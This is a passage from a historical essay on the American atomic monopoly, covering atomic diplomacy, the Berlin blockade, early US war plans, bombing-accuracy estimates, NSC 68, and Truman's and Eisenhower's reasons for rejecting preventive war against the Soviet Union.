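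By November Byrnes was publicly denying that the United States was using the bomb as a diplomatic threat. This was true in the sense that no American had threatened to use it. Such a threat would have been hard to believe anyway, since few people in Moscow or Washington could have imagined Truman bombing Soviet cities over the makeup of the Romanian government. Churchill's son Randolph visited Moscow that month and jokingly asked officials whether anyone in the Kremlin had lost a minute's sleep over an American attack. He reported that they honestly admitted they had not.

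The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe throughout the monopoly. Communists took over or consolidated power in Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and in 1948 in Czechoslovakia, which had the region's last real coalition government. Any leverage the bomb gave the United States there was not enough to secure free elections.

Stalin would surely have wanted an atomic bomb anyway, but the American monopoly made getting one urgent. The Soviet atomic project was small until his decree of August 1945. The historians Craig and Radchenko argue that Stalin, sure the Americans meant to use the weapon against him, would stop at nothing to get his own. Ruane quotes him as saying that "A-bomb blackmail" was American policy. An explicit threat that stopped short of war would have added to the urgency, and those who wanted to make such a threat were relying on the Soviets not having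 a bomb yet.

### Berlin

The Berlin blockade came closest to testing atomic coercion. Western governments wanted Stalin to reopen the roads and railways, but their garrisons in the city were small and surrounded. In July 1948 Truman sent about sixty B-29s to Britain without an accompanying demand or deadline, so Stalin had to guess what he intended.

If Truman hoped that the B-29s would make Stalin lift the Berlin blockade, they were not very effective, because it lasted another ten months. By the time Stalin lifted it, Western aircraft had fed the city through the winter and a Western counter-blockade was hurting eastern Germany. He got little in return beyond a meeting of foreign ministers. The airlift explains this outcome much better than the B-29s do.

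The bombers may have done more as a deterrent. Soviet pilots harassed the transport aircraft but did not set out to shoot them down, and the Red Army did not march into the western sectors, although it could have taken them in a day or so. But the Americans, who had the bomb, also avoided steps that might start a war. General Lucius Clay, their commander in Germany, wanted to send an armed convoy up the road to Berlin, and Washington refused. Soviet caution therefore does not by itself prove that Stalin feared the bomb.

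In *Tempting Fate*, the political scientist Avey explains that a country without atomic weapons can challenge one that has them by staying below the point at which using the weapons would seem worth the consequences. A strong challenger has to be especially careful, because it poses the most danger and so gives its opponent the best reason to use them. The Berlin blockade fits this explanation well. Stalin put pressure on the West without firing, which left Truman to decide whether to shoot first over deliveries of food and coal.

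Avey counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen in which neither side had nuclear weapons. Having the bomb therefore doesn't make every opponent give in. But these totals don't show how much it intimidates opponents, because nuclear powers tend to be large countries with many disputes, and a list of wars leaves out states that gave in before fighting began.

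### Did the bomb restrain Stalin?

Churchill said in Boston in March 1949 that he was certain Europe would already be communist and London under bombardment without the American bomb. The Red Army far outnumbered the Western forces facing it but never attacked them. In August 1945, less than two weeks after the bombing of Nagasaki, Stalin also cancelled a landing on the Japanese island of Hokkaido after Truman refused to let him occupy part of it.

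Truman's refusal may have been enough to keep Soviet troops out of Hokkaido without the bomb, because Stalin still wanted American agreement on other parts of the Far East. Kennan thought that Stalin had no plan to invade Western Europe, and if he was right, the bomb did not prevent an invasion. The Soviet withdrawal from Iran in 1946 is also weak evidence that coercion worked. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one.

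Some political scientists see more coercive leverage in the wider record. Avey cites Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, who find that nuclear states tend to prevail in crises with non-nuclear ones, and Matthew Kroenig, who finds that the side with the larger arsenal tends to win. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser dispute the claims about coercion but accept that nuclear weapons are useful for deterrence. The monopoly years fit their view better. Stalin gave up almost nothing important that he already held, but he also avoided directly attacking anything the Americans were clearly ready to defend.

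None of this tested an ultimatum directly, because Truman never made an explicit atomic threat to Moscow, and Stalin might have responded differently to a deadline than to hints. But Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war and also less willing to compromise, because they feared looking easy to intimidate. Stalin's caution would have helped Truman defend West Berlin, while an ultimatum would have required Stalin to compromise publicly by a fixed date.

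## Whether an atomic attack could have succeeded

The officers who planned the atomic air offensive, who were in the best position to know, expected a long war that would open with the loss of most of Western Europe. For much of the monopoly, they also lacked the bombs, aircraft and maps to carry out their plans. But most advocates of attacking first assumed that the United States could win, and Russell expected a short war.

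### Bombs, bombers and bases

The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, and only fifty in the middle of 1948, when the Berlin blockade began.

| Year | American bombs | Their total power (megatons) | Soviet bombs (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
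| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |

The American figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and seem to be mid-year counts. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, puts the American stock at barely fifty weapons in June 1948, while Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, counts about a hundred by the end of that year. The Soviet estimates come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* and are probably for the end of each year.

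A president could not have used even fifty bombs quickly. In 1948 all the bombs were Mark 3s, and Njolstad writes that a crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the parts and would release them only on the president's order. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the first mass-produced bomb entered production only in March 1949. At the Mark 3's pace, the 133 bombs that planners wanted to drop in a month in 1949 would have kept nine assembly teams working without a break, and a year later the Air Force still planned to use only six teams.

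The bombs weighed about five tons, so only the largest bombers could carry them. These belonged to Strategic Air Command, which the Army Air Forces had set up in March 1946 for long-range bombing. According to Battle, the command had 22 B-29s able to carry atomic bombs in 1947. By the spring of 1950 it had 512 bombers, half of them equipped to carry them, according to its *Commanders Conference, United States Air Force* (1950). This secret briefing for the Air Force's senior commanders was unusually frank about what was wrong.

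The B-29 could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back, so an attack depended on other countries' airfields. In 1950 the plan was to send 349 bombers to Britain and stage some flights through the Middle East. Three of the eight British bases had runways too short for a B-29. The bases had only a few machine guns for anti-aircraft defence, and their fuel pipelines were not in use. The B-36 could attack from North America, but Strategic Air Command had only 27 heavy bombers and could not operate them through Alaska in midwinter when the temperature fell below about minus 30.

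An attack would also have required transporting the bomb parts. Njolstad writes that until July 1952 even the non-nuclear parts had to stay on American territory. Holloway writes that in April 1951 Truman sent nuclear weapons to Guam, also American territory, for a few months, the first time since 1945 that such weapons had gone overseas.

### The Dayton exercise

General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948, and in January 1949 he sent his crews on a mock attack against Dayton, Ohio. They had to find their targets by radar from high altitude, as they would over the Soviet Union. LeMay later recalled that no aircraft completed the mission as briefed.

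In the 1950 briefing, Strategic Air Command acknowledged bombing errors of 8,000 to 10,000 feet in early 1949, though it did not mention Dayton. It blamed faulty technique, poor preparation and a lack of practice against industrial targets at high altitude. It estimated that its bombs would destroy targets within about 5,000 feet, so a typical crew attacking the Soviet Union would have missed by too much to destroy its target.

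LeMay picked his best crews and trained them hard, and their accuracy improved. By the end of 1949, the average error was about 3,000 feet on a crew's first run of the day against a target. But these crews were flying simulated attacks on Ogden, Utah, and Stockton, California, where nobody was shooting at them and the Air Force knew where the targets were.

The United States had limited intelligence on Soviet cities. Battle writes that it had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949. Much of its target intelligence came from Project Wringer, which interviewed former soldiers who had fought against the Soviet Union. In April 1950, bomber crews had target material for 60 of the 123 areas on their list. Reconnaissance aircraft would have had to photograph the other 63 after a war began. Strategic Air Command had about a quarter of the reconnaissance force it thought it needed.

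### The war plans

In 1946, staff officers began writing plans for a war with the Soviet Union. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), the first joint plan called for 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities. The United States had nine bombs, but the planners did not know this because the size of the stockpile was kept secret from them.

Pincher, also from 1946, described a Soviet attack on the Middle East and Western Europe. The planners expected 113 Soviet and 84 satellite divisions to face 17 Western divisions and overrun most of the continent. American bombers would strike back from Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for an invasion. The planners did not analyse targets in detail. A related Air Forces study found that 17 cities held two thirds of Soviet oil production, but General Frank Everest conceded that there would not be enough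 aircraft for all the bases in the plan "at any time in the near future".

The 1947 war plan Broiler called for dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven bombs on Moscow. The planners assumed a stockpile of at least 100, enough to repeat the attack if the Soviets kept fighting. Battle writes that Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some B-29 crews would have to fly one-way missions.

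In 1948 the Joint Chiefs formally approved a war plan for the first time. Under the plan, called Halfmoon, Western troops in Germany would fall back to the Rhine, resist for as long as they could, and then evacuate through French and Italian ports. The atomic attack would begin about 15 days after the Soviet attack. In early 1949 the planners updated Halfmoon, renamed it Trojan, and added a target list of 70 cities, with eight bombs for Moscow and seven for Leningrad.

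Offtackle replaced Trojan in December 1949. Its first strike, on the sixth day, would hit 32 target areas, 26 of them with bombers from Britain. In the British part of the raid, 201 bombers would cross the Soviet border from the north-west and south-west at the same time and finish bombing within about four hours. Most of these aircraft would carry no atomic bomb. Two to four of them would accompany each bomb carrier to jam radar and give Soviet gunners more targets.

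| Plan | Date | Targets | Atomic bombs wanted | Bombs in stock around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First joint plan | 1946 | 20 cities | 196 | 9 |
| Broiler | 1947 | 24 cities | 34 | 13 |
| Trojan | Early 1949 | 70 cities | 133 | 100 to 170 |
| Offtackle | December 1949 | 123 areas | Up to 292 | 170 to 299 |

By 1950 the stockpile was nearly large enough for the war plans, but the planners still did not expect a quick victory. According to Holloway, they expected that in an Offtackle war bombing would not stop the Soviet offensives and Western Europe would fall. The allies would hold Britain and North Africa, as in 1942, and eventually fight their way back onto the continent in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945.

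All these plans assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war. An American surprise attack would have had some advantages. The bombers could have been in Britain with their bombs assembled before the first day. Soviet air defences were untried, and the planners expected them to be weakest against the first raids. But the United States would have had no more bombs and no better maps. Britain would have had to agree to help start the war, and the arrival of several hundred bombers on its airfields might have alerted Moscow. The Red Army would still have faced only a few Western divisions.

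### The Harmon committee

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs how the atomic offensive would affect the Soviet war effort and will to fight. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The committee reported on 12 May 1949, three and a half months before the first Soviet atomic test. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) assumed that every bomb in Trojan's opening attack on 70 cities would reach its target. Their instructions excluded the question of whether the bombers could get there.

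On that generous assumption, the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. It could kill as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities and injure another 4 million. The oil industry was the most vulnerable. The bombs would probably wreck three quarters of Soviet refining capacity and all the plants making high-octane aviation fuel.

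The committee did not think the attack would win the war. It would not bring about surrender or "critically weaken the power of Soviet leadership to dominate the people". It would convince most Soviet citizens that their government had been right about foreign powers, unite them and "increase their will to fight". Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, slowing only later as fuel and equipment ran short. The Soviets would also retaliate with any weapons of mass destruction they had.

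Harmon and colleagues thought that no other weapon could do such serious damage as quickly as the atomic bomb, and that using it early in a war would have "transcending" advantages for American security. They also thought the shock would create a psychological crisis, which the allies could exploit if they followed up at once with armed force and propaganda. But in 1949 the allies had no army in Europe that could have followed up the attack.

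The committee had wanted to estimate the damage factory by factory, but too little was known about most Soviet cities, so it estimated how much of the Soviet urban area the bombs would damage, assuming that most industry was in built-up areas. It admitted that its percentages looked more precise than they were. The finding about morale was even less certain. The Joint Chiefs called it informed opinion on an "abstruse and controversial matter", which seems right. Japan's surrender days after two atomic bombs was limited evidence that bombing would break Soviet morale, even for someone who believed that the Soviet people were waiting to be rid of Stalin. Japan had already lost its navy, its empire and most of its cities, and the Soviet Union attacked it on the day of the second bomb.

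Germany is a more useful comparison. Its war production held up and even grew under bombing until 1944, when the weight of the raids and the advance of the Allied armies overwhelmed it. The committee expected the Soviets to find recovery harder, because Trojan's damage would come within a month and the Soviet steel and oil industries had no spare capacity. But the Soviets had amazed American engineers by how fast they rebuilt the railways the Germans had destroyed.

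### Would the bombers have got through?

The Navy doubted that an atomic attack would succeed. In October 1948 Admiral Louis Denfeld, the Chief of Naval Operations, said that the Air Force proposed to send unescorted bombers deep into defended territory to hit targets "whose locations are not accurately known". Denfeld was competing with the Air Force for funding, but the Air Force's later figures support him on both points.

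The Joint Chiefs had the question studied separately from the Harmon report by the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a team of officers and scientists working for the Pentagon, which finished by April 1950. Strategic Air Command told the commanders' conference that the group had studied intensively whether crews could hit their assigned targets and had reported favourably. LeMay had done more to fix accuracy than any other problem. In the same briefing, Strategic Air Command was pessimistic about getting past the defences. It had no long-range fighter escort, although parts of the route would be in daylight for much of the year. It rated its ability to jam Soviet radar at about 35 percent of what it should have been, and it had little more than half of the electronics maintenance staff it needed.

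A rough calculation shows how much depended on these weaknesses. The number of bombs landing close enough to destroy their targets is

hits = bombs × (1 − loss rate) × P

where P is the chance that a bomb lands within its radius of destruction, R. If half of all bombs land within a distance E of the aiming point, and the errors scatter evenly in all directions, then

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/E)²)

If R is 5,000 feet and E is 9,000 feet, the middle of the range for early 1949, P is 19 percent. If E is 3,000 feet, P rises to 85 percent. Harmon and colleagues assumed an error of 3,000 feet, and crews roughly achieved that by the end of 1949.

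The planners of 1946 expected to lose up to 35 percent of the bombers. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* gives a much lower figure for B-29s over Japan before March 1945, an average loss of 3.6 percent per mission. Soviet defences were untested, so the true rate could have been anywhere between the two. The table assumes that every lost bomber goes down before it drops its bomb.

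| Year | Bombs | Hits with 35% losses and early-1949 accuracy | Hits with 35% losses and late-1949 accuracy | Hits with 3.6% losses and late-1949 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 1948 | 50 | 6 | 28 | 41 |
| 1950 | 299 | 37 | 166 | 246 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 146 | 649 | 963 |

The column with early-1949 accuracy is the most realistic for 1946 and 1948, because LeMay's training programme had not yet started. An attack in the summer of 1948 might therefore have used up the whole American arsenal and destroyed about six targets. Even with the better accuracy, 35 percent losses would have left 32 or 33 bombs to drop, about a quarter of what Trojan required. Harmon and colleagues calculated that a quarter of Trojan's bombs would kill about 750,000 people and damage at most 9 percent of the Soviet urban area. Such an attack would have been horrible, but the German army had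 done much worse to the Soviet Union without defeating it.

All these figures are too high for an actual war because they do not account for assembly teams failing to finish bombs, aircraft turning back with engine trouble, or maps showing targets in the wrong place.

### Destroying the Soviet bomb programme

An advocate of preventive war could have wanted an attack to destroy the Soviet bomb programme, defeat the Soviet state, or keep it disarmed afterwards. Destroying the programme, the narrowest aim, looks easiest because it would need only a few bombs on a few plants. General Anderson had offered to do this in a week.

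In 1949 the planners had set some bombs aside for Soviet atomic plants, but Harmon and colleagues found that nobody had enough confirmed knowledge to assign any of those bombs to a target. They also saw no evidence that the bombs meant for the 70 cities would destroy any significant part of the atomic programme. The United States could have killed more than two million people and still left intact most of the programme that the war was meant to stop.

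In 1946 there was also little to hit, because the Soviet atomic project consisted mainly of scientists, laboratories and building sites. A bomb on Moscow might have destroyed the project's main laboratory and killed some of its leading physicists, which would have delayed the work. By 1948 the Soviets had large plants in the Urals, but American target planners still had no confirmed locations to give bomber crews. By 1950 the Soviets had made a few bombs, and an attacker would have had to find those as well as the plants.

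After the Soviet test, American planners made destroying the Soviet ability to deliver atomic weapons their first priority, as Njolstad describes. By 1953 they had plenty of bombs for this, but the task had become much harder because the Soviets had perhaps 120 of their own. Even a surprise attack that destroyed nine tenths of them would have left twelve, enough to hit London, Paris and several of the bases the American bombers were flying from.

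### Defeating the Soviet state

In 1946 and 1948 the United States could not have defeated the Soviet Union with atomic bombs, and it had disbanded most of the army it would have needed to win a conventional war. The Army shrank from more than eight million men during the war to under a million by the middle of 1947. A president who attacked in those years would have had to rebuild the Army while the Red Army occupied Western Europe.

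The United States could have used its atomic advantage more effectively in 1950, just after the monopoly ended, than at any time during it. By then it had roughly 300 bombs to the Soviet Union's five, and crews who could hit their targets. It would probably have won a long war, as the Offtackle planners expected, if it was willing to fight for several years and then liberate what remained of France and Germany. Those who advocated preventive war in 1950 were therefore slightly more realistic about its chances than earlier advocates, although none of them seems to have proposed another invasion of Western Europe.

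By 1953 the American stockpile was 23 times larger than in 1948 and had nearly 60 times the explosive power. An attack on that scale might well have destroyed the Soviet Union as an industrial country, whatever its effect on morale. But the United States gained the means to win the war at about the time the Soviets became able to destroy cities in return with atomic weapons, certainly in Europe and perhaps, with one-way flights, in America.

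### Keeping it disarmed

The Soviet Union built its first bomb after the Second World War had ruined much of its western territory and killed some 27 million of its people. Bombing 70 cities might have delayed the programme by years, but any Soviet government would then have wanted a bomb even more, and someone would have had to stop it from trying again.

The National Security Council's war aims, which the Harmon committee reprinted, required that no post-war Russian regime have the military power to wage aggressive war. They also required that any Bolshevik regime surviving in part of the country not control enough industry to fight on comparable terms with its neighbours. Someone would have had to enforce these conditions across a country of about 180 million people. The entire American Army of 1947 would have provided one soldier for every 180 inhabitants.

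Air power was the less demanding method. The Trojan planners wanted follow-up raids to "police the areas damaged" in the first attack, but in May 1949 their plans for that phase were still too undeveloped for the committee to evaluate. Such raids would also have required knowing what to bomb. The United States had failed to locate the Soviet programme in peacetime, and people rebuilding it after an atomic attack would have hidden it more carefully. Inspectors could have found more, but only if the Soviet government let them in, and the committee did not expect bombing to bring about a surrender.

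| Aim | 1946 | 1948 | 1950 | 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the bomb programme | Delay at best | Very unlikely, with plants not located | Unlikely, with a few bombs also to find | Very unlikely to destroy every bomb |
| Defeat the Soviet state | Not with nine bombs | Very unlikely without a new army | Probable, after years of war | Probable, with atomic retaliation |
| Keep it disarmed | Only with a long occupation | Only with a long occupation | Only with a long occupation | Only with a long occupation, amid much greater ruin |

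These are judgments, and someone who expected the Soviet regime to collapse under the first bombs would be more optimistic. But in the earlier example, which used invented numbers, an attack needed a 60 percent chance of permanently disarming the Soviet Union to be as good as waiting, and the real chance probably never came close. The best chance was probably in 1950 or 1951, when the United States had several hundred bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful. Even then, the United States would have had to win a third world war and garrison the Soviet Union indefinitely.

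## The reasons the government gave for rejecting preventive war

Officials recorded objections to preventive war besides military weakness. In 1950 State Department planners argued that even a successful atomic attack would resolve very little, and Truman and Eisenhower each added other reasons.

### War as the third course in NSC 68

Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of the State Department's planning staff, led the team that wrote NSC 68 between February and April 1950. They compared four courses of action: continuing current programmes, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and rapidly building up Western strength. Nitze wanted the buildup. He thought it would cost about $50 billion a year and later admitted leaving the figure out because other officials would not have agreed to the paper if it had been included. His team therefore had a motive to make the other three courses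 look bad, but they were surprisingly fair to the people who wanted a war.

NSC 68, drafted by Nitze's team, attributed two arguments to advocates of preventive war. The first was that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back its full force only because that suited it. The second was that democracies would probably mobilise properly only in the crisis of a war. NSC 68 called the second argument powerful "in the light of history" and had no real answer to it, saying only that the case against war was so strong that the free world would have to prove the argument wrong. Events gave the argument some support, since Truman did not approve NSC 68 until 30 September 1950, three months after the Korean War had begun to ease limits on military spending.

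The National Security Council paper then gives four reasons against attacking. The first is that bombing would not make the Kremlin surrender. In 1950 the United States could take the offensive only with atomic weapons, and the team thought these could "open the road to victory in a long war" but not end one quickly. The Harmon committee had reached a similar conclusion the year before.

Second, the Soviet Union could still use its armies to dominate most or all of Eurasia. The struggle to drive those armies out would destroy Western Europe's free institutions and cripple its ability to recover. This would be a reason against war even if an American victory were certain, because the war would ruin the countries it was supposed to protect.

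The third reason was that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They would probably rally behind the war, but the knowledge that their own country had started it would be "morally corrosive". Many would question whether the war was just and whether their government had honestly tried to make peace. The team expected even more doubters in Western Europe, partly because the Soviet occupiers would have killed the people most likely to speak up against them. This reason is a prediction about how people would feel, so an official could accept it without thinking that the attack would be wrong.

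Finally, Nitze and his colleagues argued that victory would bring the United States "little if at all closer" to winning the ideological conflict. They wanted the Russian people as allies in changing the Soviet system from within, and bombing them would make them less willing to help.

The government could not agree on what victory would mean, so anyone who proposed starting a war in 1950 would have been asking Truman to fight for an undefined outcome. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs found the existing objectives for a global war inadequate and asked for clear ones. Nitze's staff began another paper for the National Security Council, NSC 79, which considered three possible aims: an American peace imposed on the world, a world government, and a balance of power. Secretary of State Dean Acheson stopped the work because he expected it to leak, with disastrous results.

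### The first blow that NSC 68 allowed

NSC 68 allowed an American first strike if it was "demonstrably in the nature of a counter-attack" to a Soviet attack that was already on its way or about to come. In that case, NSC 68 called for American forces to strike with their full weight, if possible before the Soviet attack landed. This was a policy of preemption. The word "demonstrably" made it much narrower than what the Bikini board had wanted when it wrote of striking a "potential enemy".

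This permission would have been hard to use. In February 1950 Nitze told his staff that the Joint Chiefs now believed, informally, that the Soviet Union could launch a major attack from a standing start, without the usual signs of mobilisation. If so, a president might have had no good evidence until the bombers were in the air. He would have had to either wait for proof that might come too late or act on suspicion, which would have been close to preventive war.

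The team also dismissed an ultimatum, without giving a reason. It listed among "present realities" that the United States was not prepared to threaten to use its atomic superiority to coerce Moscow into acceptable agreements.

### What Truman said then and what he remembered

On 1 September 1950, a week after Matthews's speech and the day Anderson lost his command, Truman set out eight points of American policy in a radio broadcast about Korea (Truman Library, 1950). The seventh was that Americans did not believe in preventive war, which he called "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries".

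Truman based his rejection on the kind of country the United States was and did not mention whether an attack would work. That omission tells us little, since no president would say on the radio that his bombers could not win a war. But the rest of the broadcast contains a more practical reason. Truman said that Americans were fighting in Korea to uphold the rule of law against aggression, and that 53 of the 59 members of the United Nations had joined in meeting the challenge. He also said he did not want the fighting to become a general war. An American attack on the Soviet Union would have started that war and contradicted the cause for which he had sent troops to Korea.

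On 24 October, Truman told the United Nations that Americans believed another great war could be prevented. Von Neumann's joke about one o'clock depended on the belief that war was unavoidable. In January 1953, two months after the first hydrogen explosion, Truman told Congress that an atomic war was "not a possible policy for rational men". By then he based his argument on the destruction such a war would cause, whoever started it.

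Truman wrote about preventive war from memory in his memoirs, which came out in the mid-1950s. Gentile quotes their best-known line on the subject, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The argument is weak, since a short war in 1936 might well have prevented a longer one in 1939. In the fuller passage given in OnTheIssues' *Harry S Truman War + Peace*, Truman claims that he had always opposed even the thought of preventive war. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ultimatums he drafted in 1952, although he never sent them. Gentile thinks that Truman, writing after deterrence had become official doctrine, attributed it to the late 1940s, when American planners were mainly concerned with winning a war.

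The broadcast is good evidence of Truman's policy from September 1950 onward. His memoirs are better evidence of how he wished to be remembered than of his policy. The strongest evidence of his policy during the monopoly years is that he never acted on the Bikini board's proposals.

### Solarium and Eisenhower's question

Eisenhower reviewed the whole subject in the summer of 1953, his first year in office, by having three teams of officials and officers each argue for a different policy toward the Soviet Union. The exercise was called Project Solarium, after the White House room where he had discussed the idea. The teams worked in secret at the National War College. According to the State Department's record, the organisers could tell expert witnesses that they were helping with a project for the college, and wanted the charts made elsewhere to protect this cover story.

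Kennan led the team that argued for containment. The second team proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and treating any advance across it as a cause for general war. The third wanted to break up the bloc by political and covert means, even at a higher risk of war. No team recommended attacking the Soviet Union. When the teams reported on 16 July, Eisenhower remarked that the only thing worse than losing a global war would be winning one, and that there would be no individual freedom afterward.

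In August the Soviet Union tested its intermediate hydrogen bomb. On 8 September Eisenhower sent Secretary of State John Foster Dulles a memorandum, which appears in the State Department's *United States National Security Policy*. He reasoned that the United States would always have to be ready to do the Soviet Union more harm than it could hope to do in return. If that contest went on indefinitely, the cost might drive Americans into war or some form of dictatorship. In those circumstances, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

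Burnham expected an armed Soviet Union to attack, while Eisenhower worried about what decades of preparing for an attack would do to the United States. Eisenhower also raised preventive war as a conditional question, and the policy he approved the next month was designed to keep the condition from being met. NSC 162/2, which the National Security Council (1953) adopted on 29 October, treated damage to the American economy as a problem alongside the Soviet threat. Eisenhower meant to rely on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviets at a cost the country could sustain, and success would remove his reason for asking about war.

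Eisenhower also stopped planning for a single year of greatest danger. In remarks quoted in *Candor And Korea*, he said in 1953 that the danger "cannot be fixed or confined to one specific instant", and that he did not know whether it would last one year, ten or twenty. NSC 68 had settled on 1954, and a date like that gives people a reason to act before it. Eisenhower spoke instead of an "age of peril", which set no obvious deadline for attacking.

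On 11 August 1954, a reporter asked Eisenhower about growing calls for preventive war, some from people in high places. Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that the term could only mean a quick police action to avoid a much worse disaster later. He called that "an impossibility today" because it would leave several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead or mangled, and said, "That isn't preventive war; that is war." He added that he would not even listen to anyone who seriously proposed it, although he had raised the question himself eleven months earlier.

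Another reporter asked Eisenhower whether he had any reasons besides the military ones he had given. Eisenhower told a story from a Conan Doyle novel about a monk who had seven reasons for leaving the church. The first was that the church had thrown him out, so nobody needed to hear the other six. Eisenhower said he also had moral and political reasons, but preventive war was so unthinkable "in today's conditions" that there was no point in going into them. That December the planning board of the National Security Council (1954) wrote in a draft policy that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war", though the council could put off final action until January.

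Eisenhower was willing to fight a nuclear war if the Soviets forced one on him. The History News Network reports that in his second term he told the British ambassador he "would rather be atomized than communized". His refusal to start a nuclear war therefore needs an explanation other than horror of the weapons.

### The moral argument

Neither president spelled out his moral reasons. Put together from what officials did say, the argument goes roughly like this:

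1. An atomic attack would kill a great many people who had not attacked anyone.
2. Killing such people is wrong unless it is the only way to prevent a much greater harm that is almost certain to happen.
3. The harm in this case was uncertain, and there were other ways to prevent it.
4. Starting such a war would also damage the country that started it.

It is hard to deny that a preventive war would have killed many innocent people. The Harmon committee thought that bombing 70 Soviet cities could kill as many as 2.7 million people. Nitze's team described the Russians as enslaved by their own regime, and on that view most of the dead would already have been Stalin's victims. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that the bomb should not be used on "innocent men, women, and children".

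An advocate of preventive war could answer that American bombers had killed hundreds of thousands of German and Japanese civilians in a war that most Americans thought just. The fact that Germany and Japan had started that war only partly answers this point. American war plans called for bombing Leningrad in reply to a Soviet attack, and a factory worker there would be no guiltier after the attack than before it. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to bomb such people has to reject those plans too, and hardly any officials did. Those who accepted retaliation but not preventive war had to explain the difference. They could say that a threat to retaliate kills nobody unless the other side attacks, and may stop it from attacking, whereas a preventive war makes the killing certain.

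The advocates' best reply was that waiting would kill more people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a later war would kill 50 million people, and that an attack now would kill 2.7 million and be certain to prevent that war. The attack would then save lives on average if the chance of the later war was above about 5 percent. Many sensible people in 1950 thought it was higher. It seems somewhat self-indulgent to let 50 million people die to avoid killing anyone oneself, and a president has a duty to protect people as well as a duty not to kill them.

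But 2.7 million was an estimate for the opening bombardment alone. A war that included a Soviet occupation of Western Europe and several years of fighting to end it might easily have killed 20 million, since the Second World War had killed 27 million in the Soviet Union alone. An attack that led to 20 million deaths would be justified only if the later war were at least 40 percent likely. If the attack had only an even chance of preventing that war, the required likelihood would rise to 80 percent. An advocate could still believe the later war was that likely, as Burnham did, but he would be proposing a war that killed 20 million people based on a guess about what Soviet leaders would want in ten years.

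A president who attacked could never find out whether the war he had prevented would have happened, while waiting left him free to change his mind. The second premise would still permit an attack if the later war were almost certain and nothing else could stop it, but the advocates of preventive war never came close to showing either condition.

The fourth premise is the least certain. Nitze's team thought guilt over a surprise attack would corrode American society, and Eisenhower thought a global war would end individual freedom. But the United States had burned down most of Japan's cities and remained a democracy. The premise is more convincing when applied to the aftermath, when the country would have had to police a hostile continent for decades with troops or bombers. Concern for freedom was also an argument against waiting, because Eisenhower feared in his memorandum that a permanent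 state of readiness could destroy Americans' freedom too. Neither fear came true in the way he described, but nobody in 1953 could have known that waiting would be safer than war.

### Would more bombs have changed the answer?

The claim that bombing would not force a surrender depended heavily on the size of the stockpile. The American stockpile roughly quadrupled in the three years after Nitze's team wrote NSC 68, so an official who had opposed war only because it could not be won quickly would have had to reconsider.

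More bombs would have been less useful against the Red Army, which was already in the middle of Germany and could have kept advancing while the cities behind it were destroyed. Stopping it would have required Western troops or a great many small atomic weapons for battlefield use. NSC 68 recommended building up Western forces of all kinds as the alternative to war. The more this build-up succeeded, the weaker two of the paper's four reasons against attacking would become.

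A larger stockpile would not have removed the objection that people would find an attack repugnant, and would probably have strengthened it, because more people would have died. The objection mattered most among the allies, whose bases the bombers needed. Dulles (1953) recorded that in December 1953 Churchill and his Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, warned the Americans against atomic action that would be "morally repellant to most of the world". They were discussing how to respond to an enemy attack, so they would hardly have been more willing to support an unprovoked American one. With bombers that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, the United States would have needed the allies' consent less, but it would have needed their friendship just as much.

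The fourth reason, that victory would not settle the conflict, depended little on bombs. In its discussion of isolation, NSC 68 considers a future in which the Soviet Union has taken over most of Eurasia and frightened Americans turn to a surprise attack. Nitze's team wrote that "even if our attack were successful" restoring order would be an appalling task, and they advised trying other means. This passage comes closer than any other in the official papers to testing the argument on the assumption that the attack succeeds, but it also assumes a long Soviet occupation, which made the aftermath look worse than it would have in 1950.

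Eisenhower's main public reason depended on the Soviet stockpile as well as the American one. When he spoke of ruined cities in August 1954, the Soviet Union could already have destroyed some cities in allied countries and perhaps some in the United States. The council's planners expected that within about five years it would be able to cripple the United States, and that the United States would be able to do at least as much damage in return. Thousands more American bombs would not have removed that danger unless they could destroy almost every Soviet bomb before it left the ground. His reason would have been much weaker in 1947, when the Soviet Union had no bombs. An American president might then have imagined a quick police action, although the United States had only thirteen bombs.

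## Historians' explanations of American restraint

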